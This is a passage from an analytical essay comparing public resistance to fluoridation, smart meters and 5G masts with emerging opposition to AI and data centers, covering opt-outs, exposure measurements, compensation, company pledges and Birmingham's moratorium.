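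Offering people an opt-out may suggest that there is something to escape from. In *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception* (2005), Peter Wiedemann and Holger Schütz told experiment participants about precautions that authorities might take against radio waves from mobile phone networks. The information tended to make people more concerned and did not increase their trust in the authorities. The experiments tested precautions, not opt-outs, so the result applies here only if people see an opt-out as a safety measure. California's rule that customers need no reason to opt out probably helps avoid that impression, while a form that asks "Do you have a health concern?" would reinforce it.

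The rates in the table cannot show that an opt-out reduces backlash, because no utility assigned opt-outs at random. Politicians usually grant an opt-out where opposition is already fierce, so places with one will show more opposition than places without one. Complaints also tend to fade once installation is finished, so comparing one place before and after will make the opt-out look more effective than it was. Utilities install meters one district after another, so they could have tested the effect inexpensively by offering an opt-out in randomly chosen districts and counting the complaints in every district.

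Meredith Fowlie and colleagues' *Default Effects and Follow-on Behaviour* (2021) describes a trial in which the utility in Sacramento, California, randomly invited some households to join a plan with higher prices at peak hours and placed others on it unless they objected. About a fifth of those invited joined, while more than nine in ten of those placed on the plan stayed. Because the two groups were alike, the gap shows how many people accept whatever happens if they do nothing. A low refusal rate for smart meters is therefore poor evidence that the 98 percent who didn't refuse wanted one. It does show that few people objected strongly enough to act, which is most of what a utility needs to know to estimate the cost of an opt-out.

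### Which uses of AI a person could refuse

AI features inside an account are the easiest to refuse. A company that switches one off for a customer doesn't have to pay a meter reader, so a charge for refusing would be much harder to justify than PG&E's charge for refusing a smart meter. But an option to refuse is of little use if it appears only when a customer tries to cancel, as Microsoft's customers found with Copilot. Customers need a visible switch that stays off after updates.

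People often cannot completely refuse to be judged by AI, but they can refuse in part, and the Dutch separation of the smart meter from its transmitter is a useful model. A job applicant or benefits claimant could ask for a human to make the assessment. European data protection law already gives people a qualified right not to be subject to important decisions made by a machine alone. New York City's law on hiring software shows that such a right can be empty, because employers must tell applicants how to request another selection process but do not have to provide one. The human assessment also has to be about as quick as the automated one, or the delay will penalize people who choose it.

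Some uses of AI would stop working if people could refuse them. If a tax office let people decline the software that picks out suspicious returns, the first to decline would be those with something to hide. A camera that recognizes faces in a street has to scan a face before it can tell that the person has opted out. Refusal is partly workable for creative work used as training data. A company can leave a novel out of its next model, but it cannot readily remove the novel from one it has already trained. The refusal therefore has to come before training, which is an argument for opt-in.

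Other effects of AI reach people who never use it, such as the neighbours of a data center, or an illustrator who avoids image generators but competes for work with people who use them. These people can refuse only collectively, through a vote, a permit decision or a law.

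## Independent checks, disclosure and compensation

A resident cannot individually refuse a phone mast or a data center, but companies and councils can respond to her complaints. If she distrusts the company's figures, they can let an outsider check them. If she objects to how they made the decision, they can tell residents about plans sooner and build more slowly. If the project burdens her but mostly benefits other people, they can pay her or her town. Consultants often recommend these practices, but few researchers have tested whether they reduce opposition.

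### Measuring the signal near masts

The regulator Ofcom measures radio exposure near British masts and publishes the results. It inherited the programme from a government agency it replaced, according to its *Electromagnetic Field (EMF) measurements near 5G mobile phone base stations*. Schools, hospitals and members of the public can ask for a measurement at a particular mast, according to Ofcom's *Electromagnetic fields*. Its *Electromagnetic field measurements near mobile base stations* (2024) lists the sites by postcode and date. Engineers have also taken repeated measurements at the same spots in Belfast, Cardiff, Liverpool and London to see whether levels change.

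A site report, such as Ofcom's *ICNIRP Measurement Report*, gives the reading in each frequency band as a percentage of ICNIRP's limit for the public, then adds the percentages. In Ofcom's first measurements at 5G sites, the highest total was about 1.5 percent of the limit, and older networks contributed the largest share at every site.

Ofcom is not perfectly neutral. It licenses the networks it measures and gets much of its budget from the companies it regulates, so a suspicious resident could doubt its results. The UK Health Security Agency, which does not license masts, has made its own measurements and published them in a peer-reviewed journal. ISPreview (2025) reported that the agency also found exposure from 5G masts well below the guidelines.

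Telling people their own measured exposure to radio waves may not change how risky they think it is. Zeleke, Bhatt and colleagues (2019), in *Radiofrequency electromagnetic field exposure and risk perception*, randomly assigned 383 adults in Melbourne to three groups. Everyone read basic information about radio waves, and one group also read advice on precautions. The 63 people in another group carried a measuring device for about a day, then learned how much exposure from masts it had recorded. Every result was below 1 percent of the Australian limit. On a scale from 1 to 7, these people rated the risk from masts at 3.97 on average, compared with 4.02 among those who had read only the basic information.

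Seeing the readings made people more confident that they could protect themselves. Of those who saw them, 58 percent thought they needed to protect themselves, compared with 70 percent of those given basic information. The group that saw its readings was small, so the experiment could have missed a fall in perceived risk of about half a point. The researchers recruited participants at places such as libraries and sports clubs, and residents involved in a dispute over a mast might react differently.

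Many people never see the measurements. ESRI's *Public perceptions of electromagnetic fields and environmental health risks*, an Irish survey, found that 60 percent of respondents wrongly believed that urban exposure exceeds the suggested limits, although Ireland's regulator also publishes mast measurements. Even if a resident finds the report, "1.5 percent of the limit" can reassure her only if she accepts the limit.

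### Testing meters and electricity costs

A dispute over an electricity meter is easier to settle, because testers can compare the meter with one known to be accurate. In Britain, a customer who disputes a reading can ask for a test by a government-appointed examiner, whose finding binds both sides. The Bakersfield audit tested meters on a larger scale, but nobody measured its effect on opinion.

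People have more reason to trust a test if the tester is free to publish a result that embarrasses the company. University of Twente researchers published such a result when they reported that some Dutch meters overstated consumption. By contrast, Amazon paid for an analysis, released in December 2025, that concluded its data centers already cover their electricity costs, according to Power Magazine. The analysis may be right, but it would do little to reassure a resident who distrusts Amazon. A state regulator could commission the same work and publish the data.

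### Earlier notice, pilots and a slower pace

San Diego Gas & Electric, a Californian utility, is a standard example of a well-prepared smart meter rollout. Belcher, a market analyst, wrote in 2013 that the utility ran a three-stage communication programme over 90 days. Staff met community leaders in person, spoke at local events and wrote to every residential customer. The programme drew on a federal handbook on installing smart meters.

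San Diego Gas & Electric's programme may have worked, but nobody has shown that it did. Belcher relied on the utility's own documentation and gave no figures on complaints or trust. His firm also ran stock indexes of clean-technology companies, so it had an interest in smart meters succeeding. The best outside evidence is that almost all the smart meter complaints the CPUC had received by autumn 2009 came from PG&E's area. That could have other causes, since San Diego Gas & Electric had begun installing meters in large numbers only that year, about two years after PG&E, and its coastal customers use less air conditioning than people in Bakersfield.

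The San Diego programme also gave notice of a decision that the company and its regulator had already made. Residents near data centers usually want to hear about a project while the council can still reject it. Miklian describes how developers commit themselves first with options on land and then with agreements over infrastructure and tax incentives, often in confidence. A developer that has spent money on a site has a reason to defend it. In 43 counties, local news covered a data center dispute before the project's recorded announcement. Resistance there succeeded more often than average, though Miklian had too few cases to rule out chance.

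This gives developers a reason to keep quiet. Early notice might improve the decision and calm some residents, but it also gives opponents more time to stop the project. A company that wants only to avoid a fight may prefer secrecy, even if that makes the fight worse once people find out.

Some researchers have looked for a cheaper way to learn residents' views early. In *What AI Speaks for Your Community*, Wu, Han and Ren (2025) used language models to simulate the views of 1,000 residents of Taylor County, Texas, on a proposed data center. Of the simulated residents, 43.6 percent were positive, 54.2 percent were neutral and about 2 percent were opposed. In Gallup's national survey a few months later, 71 percent of respondents opposed a data center in their area. One Texas county may differ from the country as a whole, and the researchers warn that simulated opinions cannot replace residents'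 own. Still, a developer who relied on the simulation would probably have badly underestimated the opposition.

A pilot, or small trial, lets people judge a technology before they commit to it. In 2006, Stockholm ran a seven-month trial of a charge for driving into the city. Most residents had opposed the charge beforehand, but a narrow majority then voted to keep it. They had seen traffic fall, and they knew the vote would count. The fluoridation trial in Grand Rapids lost much of this value when officials endorsed the measure ten years before the trial was due to end. Pilots are even less useful for data centers, because nobody will build one for a short trial.

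### Paying people to accept a facility

Offering people compensation for the burden of a facility can make them less willing to accept it, as the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee found in *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997). They asked residents of Swiss communities that were possible sites for storing nuclear waste whether they would accept the store. Then they asked the same people whether they would accept it if the national parliament paid each resident a sum every year.

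Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013), a blog post on the paper, summarizes the main results. Among 305 residents, acceptance fell from 50.8 to 24.6 percent when the researchers mentioned payment. Among 206 residents in another survey, it fell from 41.0 to 27.4 percent. The size of the payment, up to $8,700 a person, made little difference.

The economists call their explanation crowding out. Some residents had been willing to accept the waste because it had to go somewhere and they felt a duty to do their part. The offer of money made the decision a commercial one, and many people who would have accepted the waste as a favour to the country were unwilling to sell their safety. Residents might also have taken the money as a sign that the waste was more dangerous than officials had admitted, but Frey and Oberholzer-Gee found little support for this.

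Their result is limited because the payment was hypothetical, and someone who has just agreed out of duty may feel awkward about agreeing again for cash. One of the communities, Wolfenschiessen, later voted for the store after its promoters had offered it payments, but voters in the wider canton blocked the store in 1995. Payments can also crowd out a sense of duty only where residents have one, and few do where most already oppose a data center.

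Shared ownership has a better record. Charles Warren and Malcolm McFadyen (2010) compared the Scottish island of Gigha, whose residents own wind turbines together, with nearby Kintyre, where companies own the wind farms. The islanders were more favourable to wind power, although opinion in Kintyre was mostly favourable too. Fabian Musall and Onno Kuik (2011) found a similar gap between two German towns. Each study compared only two places, and Gigha's residents had bought their whole island a few years earlier, so they had unusual experience of running things together. Ownership probably helps partly because it gives residents some control as well as income.

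### What AI companies have promised

Early in 2026, AI companies made a series of promises to the neighbours of their data centers, mostly about electricity. Customers in seven states are paying for $4.4 billion of transmission upgrades made for data centers between 2022 and 2024, according to the Kleinman Center, an energy policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania.

Microsoft's *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* (2026) has the widest scope. Besides its promises on electricity, the company said it would pay full local property taxes without asking for reductions, restore more water than it uses, train local workers and place liaison staff in major data center communities. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic vows to protect consumers from rising electricity costs* (2026) reported on February 11 that Anthropic had promised to cover the price increases its data centers cause. The White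 House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) describes a pledge that seven companies then signed with President Trump. TechInformed reported that they also agreed to pay their negotiated rates whether or not they use the power.

| Pledge | Who made it | Promise on electricity | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 13, 2026 | Microsoft | Ask regulators to set its rates high enough to cover the full cost of serving it; pay for grid upgrades | Covers only data centers that Microsoft builds, owns and operates |
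| February 11, 2026 | Anthropic | Pay for all grid upgrades its data centers need; estimate and cover price increases where it has not added new power | Makes no firm promise for capacity it leases in existing data centers |
| March 4, 2026 | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI | Build, bring or buy new power supplies; pay for the infrastructure that delivers the power | Voluntary |

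The White House chose a voluntary pledge over new legal requirements, as the law firm Perkins Coie's *White House and Leading AI Companies Commit to Ratepayer Protection* points out. Associated Press' *Trump says deal on data centers will lower electricity costs* (2026) noted that Trump offered few details. A household whose bill rises cannot enforce the pledge. State regulators can make its promises binding by writing them into the rates data centers pay. Microsoft supports a proposal in Wisconsin to charge very large customers the full cost of serving them.

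Residents also need a way to check the promises. Anthropic says it will work with utilities and outside experts to estimate its effect on prices, but people will want to know who chose the experts and whether they can publish their findings. Microsoft will publish water use for each region where it has data centers, not for each site, so a town that shares a region with several others could not tell how much water is used there. Even if a company restores water over the course of a year, a town may still not have enough on the hottest day.

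Microsoft cites Quincy, Washington, where it opened a data center in 2008, as evidence that data centers benefit towns. The town's poverty rate fell from 29.4 percent in 2013 to 13.1 percent in 2023, and the county's property tax revenue tripled over two decades. Data centers very likely brought in much of the tax money. But poverty also fell nationally, by less, over those years, and Microsoft does not compare Quincy with similar towns.

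Nobody has measured whether any of these pledges reduced opposition. Zweifel-Keegan's *What can history teach us about data center resistance?* reports that opposition to local data centers rose from 49 to 61 percent between the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring and summer surveys. The pledges did not stop the rise, but it might have been steeper without them. Researchers could learn more by comparing towns where a company has made a binding commitment with similar towns where it has not.

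Garimella (2026) argues in *Some thoughts on the AI data center backlash* that residents do not believe the companies, and that larger cash offers make them suspicious because they assume there must be a catch. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee rejected a similar explanation for the Swiss survey, but it is more plausible here because residents already distrust the companies making the offers. Garimella draws on reporting about particular towns, not on an experiment that varied the offer.

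### Agreements that a town can enforce

A community benefit agreement is a contract in which a developer commits to specific benefits, such as local hiring, noise limits or money for a fire service, and a coalition of residents or the local government agrees to support the project or stop opposing it. An early model was the 2001 agreement over a development beside the Staples Center arena in Los Angeles, in which community groups obtained commitments on jobs, housing and parks.

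These agreements address the complaint that a company can forget its promises once it has its permits, because the other side can sue to enforce them. But the agreements bind only those who sign. In Saline Township, Michigan, the board rejected a data center, and the developer and landowners sued. The township settled in 2025 on terms that included about $14 million for fire services, farmland and other local purposes. Many residents kept fighting the project, which is unsurprising because the board had negotiated under the threat of losing in court. No study has measured whether such agreements reduce opposition to data centers.

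### Birmingham's 180-day pause

Birmingham, Alabama, considered a moratorium on data centers after the neighbouring city of Bessemer rezoned land for a $14 billion data center campus in November 2025, The Birmingham Times reported. Many speakers at a January hearing complained about the lack of transparency in Bessemer, according to Bloomberg Government's *Birmingham Vote on Data Center Pause Highlights Search for Rules*. City staff had proposed a 270-day pause. On March 3, the council unanimously approved 180 days and stressed that the pause was not a ban, local reporter Bowser wrote.

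The pause gave residents a chance to speak. The council put off its vote after a protest and a long hearing in April, according to WBHM's *Birmingham City Council delays vote on regulating data centers* (2026). It approved an ordinance six to three on June 9, after another hearing of nearly three hours. Alabama Political Reporter's *Birmingham approves data center ordinance, facing public’s criticism* (2026) describes the ordinance's 20 requirements for data centers larger than 200,000 square feet or using more than 30 megawatts. They include cooling systems that recirculate water, a distance of at least 500 feet from homes, and noise studies before and after construction.

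More than 50 speakers still asked for changes. Their main complaint was that the city had dropped the April draft's requirement for a public hearing on each large project. A developer who meets the 20 requirements can now get a permit without one. City officials argued that requiring extra approval for projects that already followed the rules could expose the city to claims of arbitrary zoning. They also said they could not legally ban data centers.

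Residents also objected to the noise rule because the ordinance requires studies but sets no maximum. "A noise study without a limit is simply paperwork," one speaker said, according to Yellowhammer News' *Birmingham adopts strict new data center regulations after hours of public debate*. Ofcom's reports compare each reading with a limit that operators have to meet. Neighbours in Birmingham will learn from the studies how loud a data center is, but the rule won't require anyone to make it quieter.

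The council voted 98 days into the 180-day pause, though some speakers asked it to use the remaining 82 days. Several members replied that, according to the city attorney, waiting would let data centers already exempt from the pause seek to expand under the old rules. This was a sensible reason to act, but residents who had waited months for a say in future projects got rules that gave them no hearing on those projects. The ordinance does require developers to notify property owners within 500 feet by certified mail.

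Nobody polled Birmingham's residents before and after the pause, so its effect on opposition is unknown. The pause did produce stricter rules, the result a moratorium can most reliably achieve. Nashville's six-month pause also ended with opponents unsatisfied. *Nashville Data Center Moratorium Expires as Council Advances Decommissioning Bill* (Focal News, 2026) reported on December 2 that community groups wanted an extension, while the council was working on a bill that would require operators to plan for closing their sites.

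## How far the three cases apply to AI

A precedent is an earlier case that people use to predict or judge a later one because the two are alike in the respects that matter, which depend on the question. Knowing that phone companies put up 5G masts without a vote doesn't help in judging whether AI is safe, but it helps somewhat in predicting how neighbours will react to a data center, because masts and data centers both burden the people nearby for the benefit of a much wider area.

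Power lines may be a closer match for data centers than any of the three cases. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* describes Minnesota farmers who fought a high-voltage line in the 1970s that crossed their land to supply customers elsewhere, a situation known as the "sacrificial lamb problem". When hearings and complaints failed, some farmers shot out thousands of insulators and toppled towers, which delayed the line for years but did not stop it. Fluoridation is different because it is meant to help the same people who drink the water.

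### Choosing cases because they had a backlash

Fluoridated water, smart meters and 5G are familiar examples because people resisted them. All three arrived without individual consent, but concluding from these cases alone that the lack of consent caused the backlash would be selection bias. Testing that explanation requires a comparison with technologies that people did not resist, to see whether those also arrived without consent.

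Chlorinated water is the most useful comparison for fluoride. In 1908 the company supplying Jersey City, New Jersey, began adding a chlorine compound to kill bacteria, on the advice of the physician John Leal. He did not ask the residents or the city, which was already suing the company over its water quality. The court accepted the treatment, and other American cities soon copied it. People complained about the taste, but chlorination faced nothing like the hundreds of referendums held on fluoride. Typhoid was killing people in those cities, so the benefit of chlorine was far easier to see than a reduction in cavities. Residents in 1908 may also have expected less say in such decisions than residents in 1950.

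When American companies began selling iodized salt in the 1920s to prevent goitre, they kept plain salt on the shelf beside it so shoppers could choose, and there was little organized opposition. India later banned the sale of plain salt for eating, withdrew the ban in 2000 after objections that included an appeal to free choice, and restored it in 2005. The additive was the same in both countries, which suggests that compulsion provoked much of the Indian dispute, although small salt makers also had a financial reason to object.

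Italy's early smart meters are harder to explain. Households had no more say than in California, yet there was no comparable revolt, and every Italian household had a smart meter by 2024, according to *Smart meter roll-out across the EU-27 and Norway in 2024* (2025) by ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators. Enel's meters sent data over the power line instead of by radio, and the company began the rollout in 2001, before most people worried about what their devices recorded. Nobody has tested how much either factor mattered. Unusual trust in officials probably isn't the reason, because Italians tend to trust their institutions less than most Europeans do.

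The same device can also provoke different complaints in different places. In *Overcoming barriers and seizing opportunities for smart meters in developing countries*, Gupta, Mauzerall and colleagues analysed a survey of more than 5,000 households in Jaipur, India, taken while a state-owned utility was installing their meters. People there worried mostly about accuracy and higher bills, and much less about privacy. Local politics and community organizing also affected their reactions. The installers asked the questions and scored each household's resistance, so people may have held back some complaints. A separate, smaller survey covered households that refused the meter outright.

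These cases show that a lack of individual consent is not enough to cause a backlash. In his 2016 book *Innovation and Its Enemies*, the Harvard scholar Calestous Juma examined disputes over innovations ranging from coffee and margarine to recorded music. He argued that people resist the loss of income, identity or a way of life more than they resist novelty, particularly if they expect the benefits to go to a few. This explains the opposition to data centers and the Minnesota power line fairly well, but it explains the Italian case less well, since the meters there mainly benefited Enel.

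### What resistance achieved

Martin Bauer, a social psychologist who edited *Resistance to New Technology* in 1995, compared resistance with pain, which directs attention to the part of the body that needs it. If he is right, opponents who did not stop a technology may still have changed it, so it is a mistake to ask only whether they stopped it.

Current coverage is a starting point for judging what opponents achieved. For the United States, CDC's *2022 National Water Fluoridation Statistics* gives the fluoridation figures, and *2025 Assessment of Demand Response and Advanced Metering* (2025), by the staff of FERC, the federal energy regulator, gives those for smart meters. *Smart meters in Great Britain, quarterly update June 2026* (2026), from the energy department, DESNZ, gives the British figures. ITU (2026), from the United Nations agency for digital technologies, covers 5G.

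| Technology | Latest coverage | What resistance did |
|---|---|---|
| Fluoridated water, US | 72.3% of people on public water systems, 62.8% of all Americans (2022) | Slowed it; stopped it in many towns and, since 2025, in two states |
| Smart meters, US | 76.8% of all meters (2023) | Altered it, mainly by winning opt-outs |
| Smart meters, Britain | 75% of homes (June 2026) | Slowed it somewhat, though technical and commercial problems also did |
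| Smart meters, Netherlands | 90% of households (2024) | Delayed it, then altered it |
| 5G, worldwide | 59% of people; 86% in high-income countries (2026) | Slowed it in a few places, such as Brussels |

Of the three, fluoridation has suffered most. I Like My Teeth's *How Common Is Fluoridation* (2025) reports that it reached 60 million more Americans between 1992 and 2010, but only 5 million more between 2010 and 2022. Resistance is one possible reason for the slowdown. Others are that most big cities already had fluoridation and that small waterworks pay more per customer for it. The federal target is for 77.1 percent of people on public water systems to have fluoridated water by 2030, according to CDC's *Water Fluoridation Data & Statistics*.

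The statewide bans will push coverage further from that target. About 16.7 million people in Utah and Florida had fluoridated water in 2022, or 8 percent of the national total. If all of them lost it and nothing else changed, coverage on public systems would fall from 72.3 to about 66.5 percent. The real fall should be smaller, because some of that water contains enough fluoride naturally.

Smart meters grew from 4.7 percent of all American meters in 2007 to 76.8 percent in 2023, despite protests. Coverage reached 83.3 percent in the Pacific region, which includes California. Low coverage elsewhere is poor evidence of successful resistance. New England reached only 25.4 percent, but Massachusetts regulators rejected several utilities' plans in 2018 largely because the companies had not shown that the benefits justified the cost. Germany had reached only 2 percent of households by 2024, after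 a study for its government advised against a full rollout on cost grounds.

Opponents changed the terms on which Americans get smart meters, and are still changing them. A 2025 Colorado law requires utilities to write to residential customers 90, 60 and 30 days before installing a smart meter and explain the right to refuse it. In Britain, pv magazine's *Stricter rules for energy retailers as UK smart meter deployment slows* (2026) reports that suppliers now have until the end of 2030 to finish the rollout. More than half of the meters that large suppliers fitted in British homes in spring 2026 replaced other smart meters, so the programme is increasingly replacing its own meters instead of reaching new households.

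Gaps in 5G coverage mostly reflect differences in wealth. Only 4 percent of people in low-income countries can get 5G, while Ericsson's *Network coverage outlook* puts coverage in North America at 90 to 95 percent. Mast fires and council resolutions have had no visible effect on figures like these.

Opponents seem to have won changes when regulators could adjust parts of a technology. A smart meter can report less often or have its transmitter switched off, but a waterworks either adds fluoride or does not, so fluoridation disputes tend to end in a win for one side. AI products are easy to adjust, so resistance is more likely to change the terms of their use than to stop them completely.

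### Two arguments from history

The history of resistance to technology can support opposite conclusions, so citing only one precedent decides the conclusion in advance. Axios' *How the AI backlash could cost investors* mentions both the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s to no avail, and nuclear power, which public protest helped to slow.

Defenders of AI often argue along these lines:

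1. People feared fluoridated water, smart meters and 5G.
2. Those fears were unfounded.
3. Fears about AI are like them in the respects that made them unfounded.
4. Therefore fears about AI are unfounded too.

Only some of the earlier fears were unfounded. Research has not supported the fear that 5G masts make people ill, but high doses of fluoride are associated with lower IQ, and British suppliers did use smart meters to switch households to prepayment remotely. Worries about bills also had some basis, as Citizens Advice (2026) found that 1.2 million British households with smart meters had not received accurate bills as expected since installation.

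The argument's weakest premise is that AI resembles the three cases. The evidence against fears about 5G masts concerns radio waves and has no bearing on chatbots or automated benefit decisions. Some fears about widely imposed technologies were also correct. In the 1920s health scientists warned that leaded petrol would poison the public, but American drivers could still buy it until 1996. Anyone who counted leaded petrol among the precedents would have to give up the argument.

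Critics of AI companies tend to argue the other way:

1. Those in charge of earlier rollouts ignored the public.
2. They paid for it.
3. AI companies are ignoring the public too.
4. Therefore AI companies will pay for it.

The weak premise here is that institutions suffered for ignoring the public. British Columbia's utility finished most of its rollout before offering anyone a choice, PG&E paid a small settlement for deceiving its opponents and kept nearly all of its meters, and councils introduced fluoridation more often when they did not ask voters. The Dutch government did suffer a setback, but only because the Senate could reject its plan.

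AI companies may still suffer for ignoring people, though history alone does not establish this. The three cases better support the prediction that ignoring people hurts a company when those people or their representatives control something it needs. Towns can deny a data center a permit, for example, but companies that add AI to software face no such veto.

*Artificial Debates*, a 2026 blog post about politics and AI, makes the bolder prediction that some politician will build a movement to ban AI, because a simple demand spreads more easily than a careful one and the public already dislikes the companies. It cites Prohibition, when the United States banned alcohol for thirteen years even though many people enjoyed it. But the post also describes how Americans turned against social media, with 64 percent calling it bad for democracy by 2022. No general ban followed, although Australia barred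 under-16s from many platforms in December 2025. A ban on AI for children or for particular uses therefore seems more likely than a general one.

### Where AI differs

AI is a general-purpose technology, and its developers keep changing it. A council that approves fluoride at 0.7 mg/L knows what residents will be drinking in ten years, but a hospital that approves an AI system may get a different one after the next update, so any consent or safety test goes out of date. Smart meters change too, but questions about them remain manageable. A Dutch member of parliament asked about new meters whose measuring modules will come mostly from a Chinese company. In an answer published by the Tweede Kamer, the minister replied that the module has no switch and plays no part in sending data, although she would not release the audits. Few assurances that definite are possible about a general-purpose AI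 system. This difference strengthens the case against permanent approval, but it weakens the case for rejecting the technology as a whole, because AI's uses differ so much.

AI's developers themselves warn of grave harm, which no water company did about fluoride. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Artificial Debates* expects a populist to ask, "Why are we building it?" In a 2004 book on fears about mobile phones, the sociologist Adam Burgess argued that official precautions, taken without good evidence of harm, had made those fears more credible. AI companies' warnings could likewise lend credibility to fears that lack good evidence. But a seller's warning about its own product deserves more attention than a reassurance that it is safe. On balance, the developers' warnings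 will probably strengthen resistance to AI.

Voluntary use should weaken resistance to AI, because people judge risks they choose far more leniently than risks others impose. Smart meters had no such advantage, since few people sought them out. *Dream Machine* (Woodbridge and O'Hare, 2026) reports that 86 percent of creators in an Adobe survey used generative AI, while 88 percent of those who answered the British government's online copyright consultation wanted AI companies to need a licence in every case. The groups differ, and Adobe sells such tools, but people can use AI and still want licensing. Voluntary use makes a revolt against chatbots less likely, but it doesn't protect a company from opposition if it takes an illustrator's work without asking.

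The three cases are a weaker guide to the threat AI poses to jobs. Smart meters replaced meter readers, a small occupation, while AI could affect most office work. Reassurance about safety does not help someone who expects to lose her income. Workers in that position can win a share of the proceeds, even if they cannot stop the technology. Juma describes how American musicians refused to make records from 1942 until companies agreed to pay into a fund for musicians, though this did not stop the spread of recorded music. Similarly, Axios reports that Samsung's workers in South Korea reached a deal in 2026 after threatening to strike for a larger share of the profits from AI chips. Workers without a union will find this harder, and may turn to politicians instead.

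Finally, experts have no settled view of AI's safety. They are more optimistic than the public, as experts were about fluoridation. In a paired survey cited in *Artificial Debates*, 47 percent of AI experts and 11 percent of the public were more excited than concerned about AI. Fluoridation's promoters could point to a specific dose and its effect on children's teeth, but leading AI researchers still disagree over whether advanced AI could escape human control. This disagreement makes doubt a more reasonable ground for voting no than it was over fluoride, though it doesn't justify treating the worst forecast as established.
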